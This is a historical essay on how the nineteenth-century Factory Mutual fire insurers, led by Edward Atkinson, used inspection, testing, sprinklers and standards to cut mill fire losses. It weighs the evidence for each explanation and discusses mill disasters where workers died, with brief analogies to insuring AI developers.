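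Atkinson was patient in persuading members. Many mills ran their steam-heating pipes along the walls near the floor, where flammable material piled up against them. When he suggested hanging the pipes near the ceiling, members distrusted the idea and nearly ridiculed it. He persuaded the doubters to try it in one small room, and when they found that it warmed the floor well and saved fuel, they moved the pipes throughout their mills. Other members took longer to persuade. One, tired of being nagged to install sprinklers, advised Atkinson to take one with him for his own protection when he went to the next life.

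Most of the changes that Atkinson described as triumphs of persuasion also saved the owner money or made the factory easier to run. Where the benefit was less obvious or the expense was large, he was more willing to use compulsion. Around 1880 he became convinced that the mutual system would break down unless it could deal with the dangers of bigger and faster mills. He told his fellow insurers that automatic sprinklers "must be made a condition, cost what it might". Some were sceptical, and two were firmly opposed, but by 1900 the Boston company's members had installed them in practically all of their buildings.

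## How fire records became engineering standards

The mutuals had to find out which safeguards worked before they could make any compulsory. William Whiting had kept notes on the Boston company's fires for nearly all of its first thirty years, but nobody had sorted them by cause. Sorting them was one of Atkinson's first projects as president, and he added what he could recover about the few important fires before Whiting's time.

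When several fires seemed to have the same cause, the companies now routinely tested whether it could start a fire and looked for a remedy. If nobody sold one, they helped develop it. They sent the results to members, and their inspectors checked that the mills had acted on them.

The mutuals had plenty of fires to learn from. The Boston company paid for about three a month, and more than four in five cost it less than $1,000. A single factory owner saw too few fires to notice a pattern. An insurer of AI developers would also need many minor failures to study.

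Atkinson did not print his table of causes, but he reported that broken lanterns came first and oils second. Any such ranking depends on which step in a fire someone calls the cause. One of the company's largest losses began when a watchman dropped his lantern into a box of grease and lint below the main gears. The lint smouldered until he threw a bucket of water on it. William Rogers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explained that the water turned to steam, which spread the hot, unburned gases into fresh air, where they ignited. The flames shot up through the holes for the driving belts and destroyed the factory. Atkinson traced this loss to the bucket, though he could as easily have blamed the lantern, the lint or the belt holes.

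### Five years to make a safe lantern

After seeing the table, the company examined the lanterns in its members' mills and could not find a safe one. The lanterns had flimsy guards and joints that could melt. The only good lanterns on sale were expensive brass ones for the railways.

The company warned its members and worked with a manufacturer, later the F. O. Dewey Company, on a lantern that was both safe and affordable. It took them five years. By 1900 mills could choose from two or three suitable types, which burned animal, mineral or mixed oils.

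Atkinson wrote that no member had since suffered a considerable loss that he could reasonably blame on a faulty lantern. The new lanterns probably helped, but in the same years many mills installed electric lights, which reduced the need for lanterns, and automatic sprinklers, which could put out a lantern fire before it caused a considerable loss. A count of small lantern fires before and after the change would have been a better test. Inspection also had limits. A workman once brought in a bad kerosene lantern without the manager's knowledge, and it broke and caused a loss of just over $1,000.

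### The oil survey

Animal and vegetable oils give off heat as they react with oxygen in the air, so a pile of oily rags can catch fire by itself. Scientific American's *Spontaneous Ignition in Woolen Mills* called this danger familiar to all older manufacturers. The mutuals found that they could prevent it by adding mineral oil, which does not react in this way. A mixture of one-third mineral oil and two-thirds lard oil was safe, and with sperm oil, from whales, one-quarter mineral oil was enough. But these mixtures did not work on metal-cutting tools, so the mills' repair shops kept using pure lard oil and still had the hazard.

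Oily rags were sometimes in places where nobody had thought to look. Several mills had lost their roofs to unexplained fires. Then a tower stopped one of these fires partway through a mill, and somebody found rats' nests made of oily waste behind the boards at the eaves of the surviving half. The mutuals had members remove the boards.

Mineral oil brought a different danger. An overheated bearing started a fire at one end of a weaving room 200 feet long, and the fire jumped from loom to loom, skipping many. At the far end it melted the solder on a gas meter but did not scorch a towel hanging just below. Atkinson suspected that oil vapour had collected in layers in the air and carried the flames. Tests showed that the oil lost 24 percent of its weight or volume in ten hours at 140 degrees, a temperature that heavy bearings often reached. Floating cotton lint might also have helped spread the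 fire, but an oil that evaporated so much in a working day was plainly unsuitable.

The company asked members for oil samples and for figures on how much oil they used and what they paid for it. It compiled results for nearly 100 cotton mills. Fifty-five of them made similar cloth and had no good reason to need very different amounts of oil, yet they used between 1.3 and 2.84 gallons per 1,000 pounds of cloth. They paid from 29 cents to $1.05 a gallon, and their oil cost from 68 cents to $2.58 per 1,000 pounds of cloth. Atkinson could see no relation between price, quantity and cost.

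Atkinson printed the table with numbers in place of the mills' names and told each contributor only its own number. An owner could see how he compared with the others without revealing his costs. Atkinson joked that each contributor concluded he knew little about oil and the rest knew less.

The survey measured waste, so the company still had to find out which oils were dangerous. It found only one safe, well-distilled mineral oil, and it was patented. The others had serious faults, mainly rapid evaporation. Atkinson told their makers that he would publish a warning to all members not to buy them. When the makers threatened to sue, he urged them to do so, since he wanted to publish the facts anyway. He also advised them to settle the patent rights and change how they distilled their oil, and they did. A year later, he could not find any of the volatile oil for sale when he wanted some for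 an experiment.

By 1900 oils for ordinary cotton machinery cost between 13 and 30 cents a gallon. Petroleum refiners were also cutting their costs, so the mutuals can't take credit for the whole fall in price. Several members told Atkinson that they had saved more on lubricants in two years than they had paid for insurance. This is believable for the most wasteful mills. If insurance on a $100,000 mill cost about $340 a year after the mutual returned part of the premium, an owner who went from the highest oil cost in the survey to the lowest would have saved that much by making about 180,000 pounds of cloth a year, or 600 pounds per working day.

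### Doors, hose and electric wires

In one of the worst losses on record at the time, an iron fire door between a picker room and the main mill warped in the heat and let through the fire that destroyed the mill. A wooden door covered in tin held up better, because the tin kept air from the wood and the wood did not buckle.

Atkinson saw both kinds fail at a printing works that the mutuals did not insure. The printer had rented space in the building next door under a lease that allowed only an iron door between the two. Atkinson warned him that the door would warp, and it soon did. Elsewhere in the works, a tin-covered door should have stopped the fire, but its builders had hung it on an unprotected wooden frame. The frame burned away, and the door fell into the cellar. The wood in the recovered door had charred only a quarter of an inch deep. The mutuals' instructions for fire doors therefore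 covered how to install them as well as how to make them.

The mutuals had more trouble with hose. They tested it, told members which makers to trust, and later set a standard for "Underwriter" hose that buyers could easily recognise. Their circulars named enough makers to keep prices competitive. Yet in 1900 members were still trying to buy hose for less than safe hose cost to make. Unlike better oil, better hose did not lower a mill's running costs, and it benefited the owner only if he had a fire.

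Early electric lighting used bare wires, sometimes strung one directly above another. It caused frequent fires in its first year, though none was very costly. The mutuals' experts immediately wrote installation rules and extended them as the technology developed. According to Atkinson, they never had to change the rules in any important respect, and by 1900 the Boston company had not suffered a considerable loss from electricity.

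The mutuals acted on acetylene gas before it had caused them any losses. Acetylene can explode when it makes up 3 to 82 percent of a mixture with air, compared with 7 to 29 percent for coal gas, and it ignites at a lower temperature. The mutuals told members that they were unlikely to insure factories that used it. This position was easy to take because nobody had yet shown members that acetylene would be cheaper than electric light.

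### What a slow-burning mill looked like

Mill builders had been using slow-burning construction for decades, and the mutuals turned it into standard plans. Brick walls and rows of square wooden posts held up heavy beams. Thick planks laid across the beams formed the floor. The floors had no plaster ceilings beneath them, so firemen could see the underside of every floor and get water to it.

The mutuals wanted stairs and driving belts in separate enclosures, so that fire could not spread through them from floor to floor. They preferred a nearly flat plank roof to a pitched one with an attic. Their plans for tall storehouses gave each floor its own outside entrance.

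The mutuals' tests also showed that square wooden posts were better than posts tapered towards the top, which builders commonly used. The mutuals recommended trimming the corners and boring a hole down the centre, with cross-holes near each end, to let the timber dry. They warned against oil paint on timber that had seasoned for less than three years, because the paint trapped moisture and caused rot.

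C. J. H. Woodbury, who became an officer of the Boston company in 1888, helped share this knowledge with other engineers. His book *The fire protection of mills; and construction of mill-floors*, first published in 1882, included tests of full-size mill columns and had reached a third edition by 1889.

No fire had burned through the plank floor of a workroom in the buildings Atkinson supervised. He knew of one case in a storehouse, where burning jute made a hole in the floor and firemen aimed their hose through it. Fires that spread between storeys went through belt holes, lift shafts or stairways.

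The mutuals did not try to design a fireproof factory. Atkinson thought they would have achieved little if safer buildings had not also been economical. Some owners had reasons besides safety to rebuild. In an 1888 lecture printed in Scientific American, Woodbury described a cotton company that added a one-storey mill to its older one. The new mill had better light, and its yearly savings on gas equaled 6 percent of its construction cost. Woodbury thought the design of modern mills had come from slow, steady improvement rather than from any one person.

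### The engineers and their laboratory

At first the mutuals relied on outside scientists. Professor John Ordway, for example, invented an instrument for measuring friction after the company had tested and rejected every existing one. In 1886 they hired a full-time engineer, John R. Freeman. He had studied civil engineering at MIT and then worked for a water-power company in Lawrence, Massachusetts, according to MIT's *Biography of John R. Freeman (1855-1932)*.

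Freeman reorganised the inspectors and experimented with pumps, pipes and hoses. He persuaded pump manufacturers to adopt a common standard, the "Underwriter" pump. *More than a century of technical integrity*, a history by FM Approvals, the testing arm of today's FM, says that engineers still base their sprinkler pipe calculations on his results. Outside the mutuals, the American Society of Civil Engineers gave him gold medals in 1889 and 1891 for papers on hydraulics, according to Grace's Guide, a reference site on industrial history.

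FM Approvals' *130 Years of Loss Prevention and Standards* (2016) dates the mutuals' laboratory to 1886, apparently counting from Freeman's first experiments. By 1900 the companies jointly ran a laboratory in the basement of their Boston offices. One experiment there tested the common belief that rats start fires by gnawing matches. The first rat ignored the matches for two weeks before gnawing them and setting them alight, while the second began gnawing immediately.

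The laboratory's experts had no financial interest in the products they tested. This mattered because salesmen were constantly offering members new oils, lamps and fire extinguishers, some of which were fraudulent. The promoters of one new extinguishing method promised for weeks to send samples for testing but never did, and Atkinson told members who asked about it that he was suspicious. However, the experts, like the inspectors, worked for companies with mill owners on their boards.

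In 1897 the laboratory published a nine-page list of approved electrical fittings, such as fuses, switches and waterproof lamp sockets. FM Approvals dates the first published list of approved sprinklers, valves and hoses to 1907, but Atkinson was already offering lists of accepted sprinklers and hose in 1900. The 1907 list may therefore only have been the first to combine such lists.

### Why members paid for research that others could use

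The mutuals gave free plans and lists, which Atkinson called "missionary documents", to architects and mill engineers as well as to members and applicants. An owner could follow the advice without joining a mutual.

Members could still save more than the research cost them. If it reduced fire losses by one cent per $100 of insurance, they would save $100,000 a year on the $1 billion that the mutuals insured in 1900. The owner of a $100,000 mill would save only $10 a year, so he would never have paid for five years' work on a lantern by himself. Members would save the same amount even if outsiders bought the lantern too.

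Giving the documents away probably also helped the mutuals find new members. An outsider could make his mill safer by copying the plans, but he had to join to get returned premium. Members also benefited when other people's buildings became safer, because they kept goods in city warehouses that the mutuals did not insure.

Publication could also stop other people from patenting the same ideas. Atkinson had invented a self-closing fire door with a lever that was released when solder melted, and he had published the design. Many years later, a man with a patent on a similar lever won a court decree in Chicago and demanded royalties on most of the country's sprinklers. The case ended because Atkinson's door predated the patent by a year.

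### How far the standards spread

Builders outside the mutuals used the mutuals' work. *30 Details*, a chapter of a building manual, directs readers who want to know more about mill construction to the mutuals' inspection department. But in *On Safeguarding of Life in Theaters* (1905), Freeman judged that fire prevention in theatres was ten to twenty years behind that in the best factories. Based on insurance rates, he estimated that the fire hazard to theatre property was ten to twenty times that of a modern factory.

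Good advice was not enough where nobody could enforce it. Atkinson once wrote to the mayor about a building under construction, predicting how a fire there would bring down the taller one across the street. An official inspector agreed that the building was dangerous, but it complied with the law, so the work went on. Seven years later a fire started there, destroyed the building opposite and killed several people. The fire marshal copied Atkinson's letter into his report to describe what had happened.

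Some of the mutuals' standards eventually became national ones. The American National Standards Institute has adopted FM's standards for wall panels, roofs in high winds and flood barriers, among others. Early rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, also required equipment for use in hazardous locations to have approval from certain testing laboratories, including FM's. FM Approvals says that many more manufacturers of electrical products then applied for certification.

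## What reduced the losses: the evidence and the competing explanations

Atkinson believed that prevention explained the Factory mutuals' low losses. His main figure is the Boston Manufacturers Mutual's average annual loss over its first fifty years, which was 16.5 cents per $100 insured. The company paid $4,024,749 for fires in that time, so it must have written about $2.4 billion of insurance, counting each year's cover separately.

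An average can't show whether losses fell, and Atkinson's book doesn't give the losses for each year. He referred readers to diagrams in the company's annual reports and said that losses before 1878 had varied greatly from year to year.

### What the loss figures measure

The fifty-year average mostly reflects the years after Atkinson became the company's president in 1878. Judging by its premiums in 1850–51, 1865 and 1878, the company wrote roughly $400 million of insurance before 1878 and $2 billion afterwards.

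Losses in the early period are uncertain. By 1879 Atkinson's ten classes of mill had lost anywhere from 10 to more than 60 percent of their premiums, so the overall loss was probably between 9 and 60 cents per $100. The figures in his book are therefore consistent with either a fall or a rise in losses afterward. If the early loss was 30 cents, the average after 1878 must have been about 14 cents, roughly half as much. If it was 12 cents, the later average must have been about 17 cents.

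He forecast future losses of ten cents or less. He started with 16.5 cents, subtracted 2.5 cents for five large fires, and then subtracted at least four more cents for other large losses that he thought automatic sprinklers would have prevented.

Figures for other insurers give some idea of how good the Boston company's record was:

| Insurers and period | Fire losses per $100 insured | Origin of the figure |
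|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts stock companies, 1858 | 31 cents | Official estimate |
| Massachusetts stock companies, 1859 | 62 cents | Official estimate |
| Massachusetts mutual fire companies, 1858 | 13 cents | Official estimate |
| Massachusetts mutual fire companies, 1859 | 17 cents | Official estimate |
| Boston Manufacturers Mutual, 1850–1900 | 16.5 cents | Atkinson, from company records |
| All American fire insurers, about 1899 | About 32 cents | Rough calculation from Atkinson's national figures |

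The Boston company's losses were about the same as those of ordinary Massachusetts mutuals in 1859. But those mutuals collected only 28 cents per $100, while the Boston company's first members deposited about a dollar. Insurers evidently thought mills were several times as dangerous as the property ordinary mutuals covered. Either the insurers were wrong about mills in general, or the Boston company's mills were unusually safe.

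The national figure is less certain. Americans paid $132 million for fire insurance in 1899, and Atkinson thought the Factory mutuals covered about 4 percent of the country's insured risks. That share implies about $25 billion of insurance nationally, at an average premium of 53 cents per $100. If claims took 60 percent of premiums, as they had in 1882, losses were about 32 cents per $100. This average includes houses, shops and churches, so it is a poor guide to what stock insurers lost on mills.

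If the Boston company spent 22 percent of its premiums on expenses, as ordinary Massachusetts mutuals did, its members' net cost was about 35 cents per $100 at 1878 rates.

### How much selection could explain

Suppose a company insures equal amounts on good mills that lose 10 cents per $100 insured and bad mills that lose 50 cents. Its average loss is 30 cents. If it drops the bad mills, the average falls to 10 cents, but the same mills burn as before.

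FM attributes "dramatically fewer losses" to prevention and inspection, but its founders' choice of which mills to insure would have lowered losses too. The Boston company's cancellations of 1878 and 1879 would have had a similar effect.

Selection probably mattered from the start. If the first Boston deposits were three-quarters of the stock rate, stock insurers would have charged about $1.33 per $100 for the same mills. Assuming they expected to pay out 60 percent of that, they expected losses of about 80 cents per $100, nearly five times the Boston company's eventual average. Selection must explain some of the gap, though stock insurers may also have been overcharging for a kind of property they disliked.

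Selection is a less convincing explanation of the whole record after 1878. The company's business more than doubled on average over the next two decades, so it was not simply shrinking to a core of excellent mills. It also changed the mills it kept. Between 1880 and 1900 its members installed automatic sprinklers in practically all of their buildings.

### What sprinklers did

An automatic sprinkler is a valve on a ceiling water pipe, held shut by solder. The heat of a fire melts the solder, usually at 155 or 160°F, and water sprays on the fire below.

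In *Yale Readings in Insurance* (1909), Frederick C. Moore gave figures for 8,942 fires reported over more than twelve years in buildings with sprinklers. Moore worked for the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, a stock insurer, so he had no reason to flatter the mutuals. Sprinklers put out 5,791 of the fires (65 percent) unaided and were practically useless in 483 (5 percent). In the rest, people also used other equipment. About four-fifths of the fires opened twelve or fewer sprinklers.

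These numbers overstate what sprinklers saved, because many of the fires would have stayed small without them. Most of the Boston company's fires were small, even though many of its mills had no sprinklers for decades. If sprinklers greatly reduced losses, they must have done it by stopping the few fires that would otherwise have destroyed a mill.

Atkinson looked at the Boston company's four largest losses, which cost it $567,925, or 14 percent of everything it paid in fifty years. None of the four buildings had automatic sprinklers where the fire began. One had sprinkler pipes that somebody had to turn on by hand. The firemen arrived promptly, but the heat had jammed the valves.

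He was certain that automatic sprinklers would have prevented all four losses. He may have been too confident about two of them, in which gas from slowly burning stock exploded and blew down the dividing walls. A smouldering fire can give off a lot of gas before it heats the ceiling enough to melt the sprinklers' solder. Still, if a fire had broken into flame, the sprinklers would have put water on it within minutes, without anyone having to reach a valve.

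The mutuals had feared that fire would spread through a room of spinning machines too fast for sprinklers to respond. Then a fire broke out in a mill that had replaced its dangerous roof with a plank one a year earlier, and the sprinklers easily contained it. Atkinson was sure that the same fire would once have destroyed the mill. He credited the sprinklers, although the new roof probably helped.

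By his figures, sprinklers would have taken about fifteen years to pay for themselves by preventing insured losses. They cost about $1.00 per $100 of property, and he thought they would have prevented about 6.5 cents of those losses a year. The true saving was larger, because his figure leaves out the fires that sprinklers had already stopped and the business that owners would have lost. Even so, an owner could reasonably have hesitated to install them.

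Edward Kilburn and Thomas J. Borden had installed sprinklers on their own initiative, and Atkinson relied on their experience when he began pressing other members to do the same in 1880. Getting sprinklers installed across the membership took twenty years, with more than half the work done in the first ten. Some members would probably have bought sprinklers eventually, but it is hard to believe that nearly all would have done so by 1900 without pressure.

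Moore also gave good reasons to think that inspection mattered. Sprinklers corroded in dye-houses, and workers coated them with paint or whitewash. Employees shut off the water for repairs and forgot to turn it back on. Owners added partitions and racks that left spaces unprotected. He wrote that the good record of sprinklers depended on continual inspection and the owner's cooperation, but he had no figures to show how many more sprinklers would have failed without inspection.

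### Oil, electric light and city water

Some fires would have become less common even if the mutuals had done nothing. Mineral oil almost eliminated spontaneous fires in oily waste from cotton factories, and mills were already adopting it as a lubricant before 1878. Owners had good commercial reasons to change oils.

Electric light probably explains less of the fall in losses. The Boston company at one time insured at least 150 properties lit by kerosene lamps, which had never caused it a considerable loss except through bad lanterns, so replacing them could not have saved much. Gas was more dangerous because pipes broke during fires and fed the flames. Electric light removed some of that danger, but so did the outside shut-off valves that the mutuals wanted members to fit.

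Bigger, faster mills and early electric wiring also brought new dangers, so even if losses per $100 had stayed the same, the mutuals might have been preventing more fires than before.

National fire losses give little sign that modern technology was making buildings safer in general. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' yearly estimates, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 64*, rose from $64 million in 1878 to $154 million in 1899. But the country had far more property to burn by 1899, so the rate of loss may have risen much less, or even fallen.

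On the available evidence, better public water supply is the weakest of the general explanations. Atkinson partly credited the water supply for the low losses in the large factory cities, but much of that water came through the mills' own pumps. Public supplies were also unreliable. In the early 1880s, the hydrants in New York's dry goods district had no pressure at street level for much of every day.

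The *Yale Readings* report that fire losses averaged 33 cents per person in six European countries, against $3.02 in the United States in 1908. Rouen had 29 fires in one year, while Hartford, a city of about the same size, had 447 in a later year. The book credits European masonry more than fire brigades, since Rome's firemen relied mainly on buckets and extinguishers. But masonry can't explain everything, because the book also reports that Paramaribo, in Dutch Guiana, was built entirely of wood and had gone forty-five years without a serious fire.

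### A comparison that could separate the explanations

The mutuals had the records for a much better test. Their members installed sprinklers over twenty years, so in 1888, for example, some mills had them and others did not yet. Both groups had passed the same selection, used similar oils and had the same inspectors. If losses fell only at the mills with sprinklers, sprinklers would be the likely reason. Comparing each mill with its own record before installation would make the test even better, because the most careful owners may have bought sprinklers first.

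Measuring the effect of inspection would require data on mills with the same equipment but different inspectors, such as sprinklered mills that stock insurers covered. Comparing losses at isolated mills over time would help separate out the effect of public water, since many of those mills had none. Testing the effect of selection would require records showing whether the mills whose policies the company cancelled in 1878 and 1879 burned more often than those it kept.

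Atkinson did not publish any of these comparisons, and later writers do not seem to have made them. He had by far the best opportunity to make them, because he kept records of the causes and costs of fires at individual mills and knew when the members installed their sprinklers.

### The Salem fire of 1914

The Naumkeag cotton mills in Salem had nearly everything the mutuals asked for. Smith's report describes good standard mill construction with sprinklers throughout. Two pumps could each deliver 1,000 gallons a minute from the river, and two mains brought city water. The sea bordered the property on three sides, but cheap wooden tenements had gradually filled the open land on the fourth. The mutuals knew about the tenements but thought the mill's equipment could protect it.

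On June 25, 1914, a fire broke out among shoe-material workshops more than a mile from the mills. At about 6 p.m. the wind shifted and drove it through the tenements towards the mills. Two of the mutuals' men were there. The pumps were running and the hoses were ready, but no public fire engine was near enough to help. Many of the mill firemen had watched their own homes burn, and some had already left.

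The fire reached the wooden cotton storehouses shortly before 7 p.m. and then attacked 1,500 feet of mill frontage. Sprinklers on the outside of the weaving shed worked at first, until the heat seemed to turn their water to steam. At about 9 p.m. one pump broke down. Machinists repaired it within about fifteen minutes, but the pressure did not recover, probably because so many sprinklers had opened by then. The men gave up one mill, closing valves to save water for the rest. Soon after 10 p.m. the heat and smoke forced them out, and they left the pumps running.

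Only two buildings survived. One, a low brick storehouse with double fire doors, still held at least 1,300 bales of undamaged cotton. The other, a concrete storehouse, had taken the full force of the fire on one side. Shutters closed automatically behind its wired-glass windows, and the inside stayed so cool that no sprinklers opened.

City water was no help because its pressure, normally about 50 pounds per square inch, fell below 10 at the mill. Salem's reservoir held 19.5 million gallons that morning and lost only half a million during the fire, so the pipes apparently could not deliver enough water.

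The mutuals lost about $3 million. That would be 30 cents per $100 of the $1 billion they had insured in 1900, nearly twice the Boston company's average annual loss rate. They probably insured more by 1914, which would lower the rate, but it was still a very large loss from one property.

Atkinson had written that fifty years' experience proved "conclusively" that mills in factory cities were safer because they stood close together. His evidence concerned fires that started in or near protected mills, and the Salem fire did not disprove it. But fifty years was too short to rule out a disaster of this kind. If the mutuals had faced a 6 percent chance of one each year, they would have had about a 5 percent chance of getting through fifty years without any.

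The fire did support Atkinson's older reason for refusing city warehouses, that a careful owner could not control a dangerous neighbour. The Naumkeag mills had acquired such neighbours after they were insured. Sprinklers remained good protection against a fire that began inside one room, but Moore had warned five years earlier that they were much less dependable once a fire opened many of them.

Two wooden shoe factories near the edge of the burned area did better. Both had sprinklers, though the companies that insured the Naumkeag mills did not insure or inspect either one. In one, the sprinklers ran out of water, but a brick fire wall stopped the fire with help from the fire department. The other lost its top storey, but its sprinklers had enough pressure from the city water supply to save the floors below.

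### Would a stock insurer have done the same?

Mutual fire insurers could still fail. The first American mutual, founded in Charleston in 1735, lasted only until a major fire in 1741, according to Baranoff. Economists have nevertheless suggested reasons why mutual ownership might help prevent losses.

One explanation concerns conflicts between owners and customers. A stock insurer can raise capital more easily than a mutual, but its shareholders may gain at the policyholders' expense. *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance* discusses this trade-off and notes that Henry Hansmann examined such problems in insurance in 1985. When Atkinson helped settle claims after the Boston fire of 1872, he saw that many stock policies had so many exceptions in small print that they covered only the "skeleton" of a building. The mutuals used simpler contracts, partly because the founders expected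 members to act in good faith toward one another. In four cases, the mutuals also reopened settled claims and paid more because the owners had left damaged property out of their claims.

Owners who worried less about disputed claims might have been more open with inspectors, but also more careless, because they could count on being paid.

Smith and Stutzer argue that unequal information explains the contracts mutuals offer better than conflicts between owners, managers and customers do. A mill owner knows more than his insurer about how well he maintains his hose. A mutual can ask him to share the pool's losses, and it may get information from him more easily. The Boston company's oil survey fits this idea, because nearly a hundred mills reported what they paid for oil. But stock insurers also learned to collect such information. By 1909 Moore's company employed engineers who studied factories,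 recommended changes and cut premiums for owners who made them. Moore said the savings often paid for sprinklers and related improvements within four or five years.

Legal scholars have debated whether insurers in general can act as regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the two sides. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers resemble regulators because they must judge how likely harm is and which precautions are worthwhile. They gave examples of insurers that enforced safety codes, audited customers and paid for research.

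Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions.

The Factory mutuals' joint inspectors did not have to please a customer to keep his account, which avoided some of the problems the sceptics describe. Box-ticking was harder to avoid, as the worthless hose shows.

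Trout proposes a stricter test. Insurance has a "net regulatory effect" only if it reduces harm compared with having no insurance, after allowing for the carelessness that insurance encourages. The mutuals' record is less clear by that standard. The figures suggest that their mills burned less than stock insurers expected of mills in general, but they don't show that the mills burned less than they would have without insurance. Being uninsured may also have made owners careful, since they had taken exceptional care of uninsured picker rooms.

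In Atkinson's own time, *The Standard*, Henry George's paper, claimed that he did not save buildings from fire and that insurers only distributed the losses. It said that fires in New Hampshire had fallen by 30 percent when insurers boycotted the state. *Mutualism in the Service of Capital*, which reports the attack, calls it a "gross slander" of an admirable institution. The quoted passage gives no source for the figure. If the figure was right, it would show that ordinary fire insurance made people careless, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of an insurer that inspected mills and dropped negligent owners.

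### Which parts of the system have the best support

Automatic sprinklers are the best-supported explanation for the reduced losses. They worked for stock insurers' customers as well as for members of the mutuals, and the mutuals' worst fires show how severe losses could be without them. There is also good evidence that inspection helped, because neglected sprinklers often failed, but nobody measured how much the quarterly visits further reduced losses.

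Separating dangerous rooms and improving construction come next. In Moore's example, a cotton mill without sprinklers paid $1.50 per $100 if its picker room was inside the main building, and an average of 65 cents if the picker room was behind two walls and two fire doors. These figures are insurance rates, not fire records, but a stock insurer had no reason to give such a large discount unless it expected lower losses.

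Selecting which factories to insure and using mineral oil almost certainly helped reduce losses, though we don't know by how much. The evidence that public water supplies helped is weaker. The evidence that mutual ownership itself prevented fires is weaker still, because stock insurers later used the same methods. The strongest case for mutual ownership is that it led to prevention work sooner. The mutuals began to press for sprinklers in 1880, and Atkinson dated the stock insurers' determined efforts at prevention, especially in Boston, to about 1890.

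## When the harm falls on others: mill workers, ships, law firms and nuclear plants

The Factory mutuals' loss tables did not count deaths. Atkinson sorted the Boston company's fires by how much it paid for them, so a fire that killed a weaver and did $500 of damage to cloth would have been one of 1,623 losses below $1,000. The mutuals insured buildings, machinery and stock, so a worker's death cost them nothing, and it usually cost the mill owner very little.

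Protecting a mill could still protect the people inside it, but how well depended on the danger they faced, as two disasters in Massachusetts show.

### The Pemberton Mill

The Pemberton Mill in Lawrence was five storeys high and less than seven years old when it collapsed on the afternoon of January 10, 1860. At least 600 people were working in the main building. Rescuers dug for hours and brought out many survivors. Late in the evening a rescuer broke a lantern, and the oily wreckage caught fire around the people still trapped in it.

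Published death tolls mostly range from 88 to 145, according to US Deadly Events' *1860 — Jan 10, building collapse and fire, Pemberton Cotton Mills, Lawrence, MA*. The best-documented count is 90 (76 dead and 14 missing), from a list of names that a former mayor of Lawrence published shortly afterwards. That count may be too low, because many of the workers were Irish immigrants who may have had no relatives in the country to report them missing.

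The mill was excellent by the standards of fire insurance. *An Authentic History of the Lawrence Calamity*, a book that newspapermen compiled in 1860, describes heavy plank floors, exposed beams and five pumps, with perforated water pipes and a hose in every room. A Lawrence resident said the mill paid the lowest insurance rate for property of its kind. None of the equipment helped once the building fell, because the collapse wrecked the mill's own water system.

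The Boston Evening Transcript's *The Lawrence Catastrophe* reported the coroner's jury's verdict on February 3. The jury blamed faulty iron supports, poor masonry and the weight of machinery that the owners had recently added to increase output, according to the Journal of the Civil War Era's *The Other Lawrence Massacre* (2018). It held four engineers and architects especially responsible, but none was punished. It also cleared the mill's past and present owners, which is hard to reconcile with its finding about the machinery.

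A fire inspector could easily have missed a badly cast column, but other people had noticed signs of trouble. Workers said that the building swayed when the looms moved in unison, and the man in charge of the brickwork testified that he had warned the engineer about weak walls. An insurer that asked about the building's strength might have learned this. The mutuals later tested wooden posts and found a way to brace mills that shook badly, by fixing angled timbers between the posts and the floor beams. This protected the workers as well as the machinery.

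The mutuals also had limited power over the Pemberton's owners. Four Factory mutuals insured the mill for a total of $92,500, and 26 other companies covered the remaining $322,500. If the mutuals had refused to renew their policies, the owners would have had to replace less than a quarter of their insurance.

The insurers eventually reached a compromise with the owners and paid them what the property had been worth after the collapse but before the fire. The number of deaths did not affect that sum. The injured and the bereaved depended on a public relief fund.

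### The sixth floor of the Granite Mill

On September 19, 1874, friction in a spinning machine set fire to oily cotton on the fourth floor of Granite Mill No. 1 in Fall River. The fire killed 23 people, most of them children. *Terrible Fire at Massachusetts*, an early newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, estimated 40 dead and 80 injured, but the figure of 23 was in print within a week and later accounts repeat it.

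People on the lower floors got out safely. The fire then climbed the tower that held the only staircase and cut off the fifth and sixth floors, where the youngest employees worked. People could hear the alarm only on the floor where somebody sounded it, so those on the sixth floor knew nothing about the fire until smoke had filled the stairs. Neither the mill's fire escapes nor the fire department's ladders reached the sixth floor. Some workers climbed down a rope until it burned through, and others jumped 60 feet.

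The coroner's jury found that the mill's tanks, pumps, pipes and hoses lacked water that morning. It also concluded that either an earlier warning or enough fire escapes would have saved many of the people on the sixth floor.

Atkinson does not mention this fire, and the mutuals may not have insured the mill. Some of their later requirements would probably have saved lives there. Inspectors visiting every quarter might have found the dry pipes, and automatic sprinklers might have put the fire out on the fourth floor. The mutuals also pressed owners to remove upper storeys and pitched roofs from tall mills, which would have left fewer people working so far above the ground.

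But a second staircase or a louder alarm would have done little to protect the property. The insurers would have paid for much the same damage even if everyone on the sixth floor had escaped. Even the separate stair towers the mutuals favoured could trap people on the upper floors if a tower was their only way down and smoke got into it.

Atkinson devoted several pages to oil but wrote only that fire escapes in the mills "were dealt with". He did not say whether the company ever refused to insure a mill because it lacked a second way out.

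Atkinson did worry about people. A fire officer once took him to a brush factory in four old Boston houses, where 200 women and children worked near dangerous drying ovens and had only one or two usable staircases. He described the factory in a newspaper without naming it. The owner recognised it, thanked Atkinson, and built a safe one with his help.

Boston's public schools were less responsive. Apart from one or two staircases, the children's only way out was a folding iron ladder with a padlock at the bottom. Atkinson appealed to one mayor and school committee after another, and each told him that somebody else was responsible. After about twenty years he sent a man to check, and the man found a padlock too rusty for the janitor to open. By then Atkinson had given up and expected no change until a fire killed some children.

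His company did not insure the schools, so he had no coverage to refuse them. He could refuse to insure a mill, but the company had a financial reason to do so only when a hazard threatened property.

The law gave mill owners little reason to ask for more. Some survivors of the Granite Mill fire sued the company for failing to provide a proper exit from the sixth floor. One of them, Ellen Jones, took her case to the state's highest court and lost. Under the fellow-servant rule of the time, a company did not have to pay when one employee's carelessness injured another.

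### When the insured loss is a debt

If mill owners had owed money to injured workers, they could have bought liability insurance from a mutual. The mutual would then have paid less in claims whenever a staircase saved a worker's life. But what a policyholder owes depends on what victims can prove, which creates a problem that fire insurance largely avoids.

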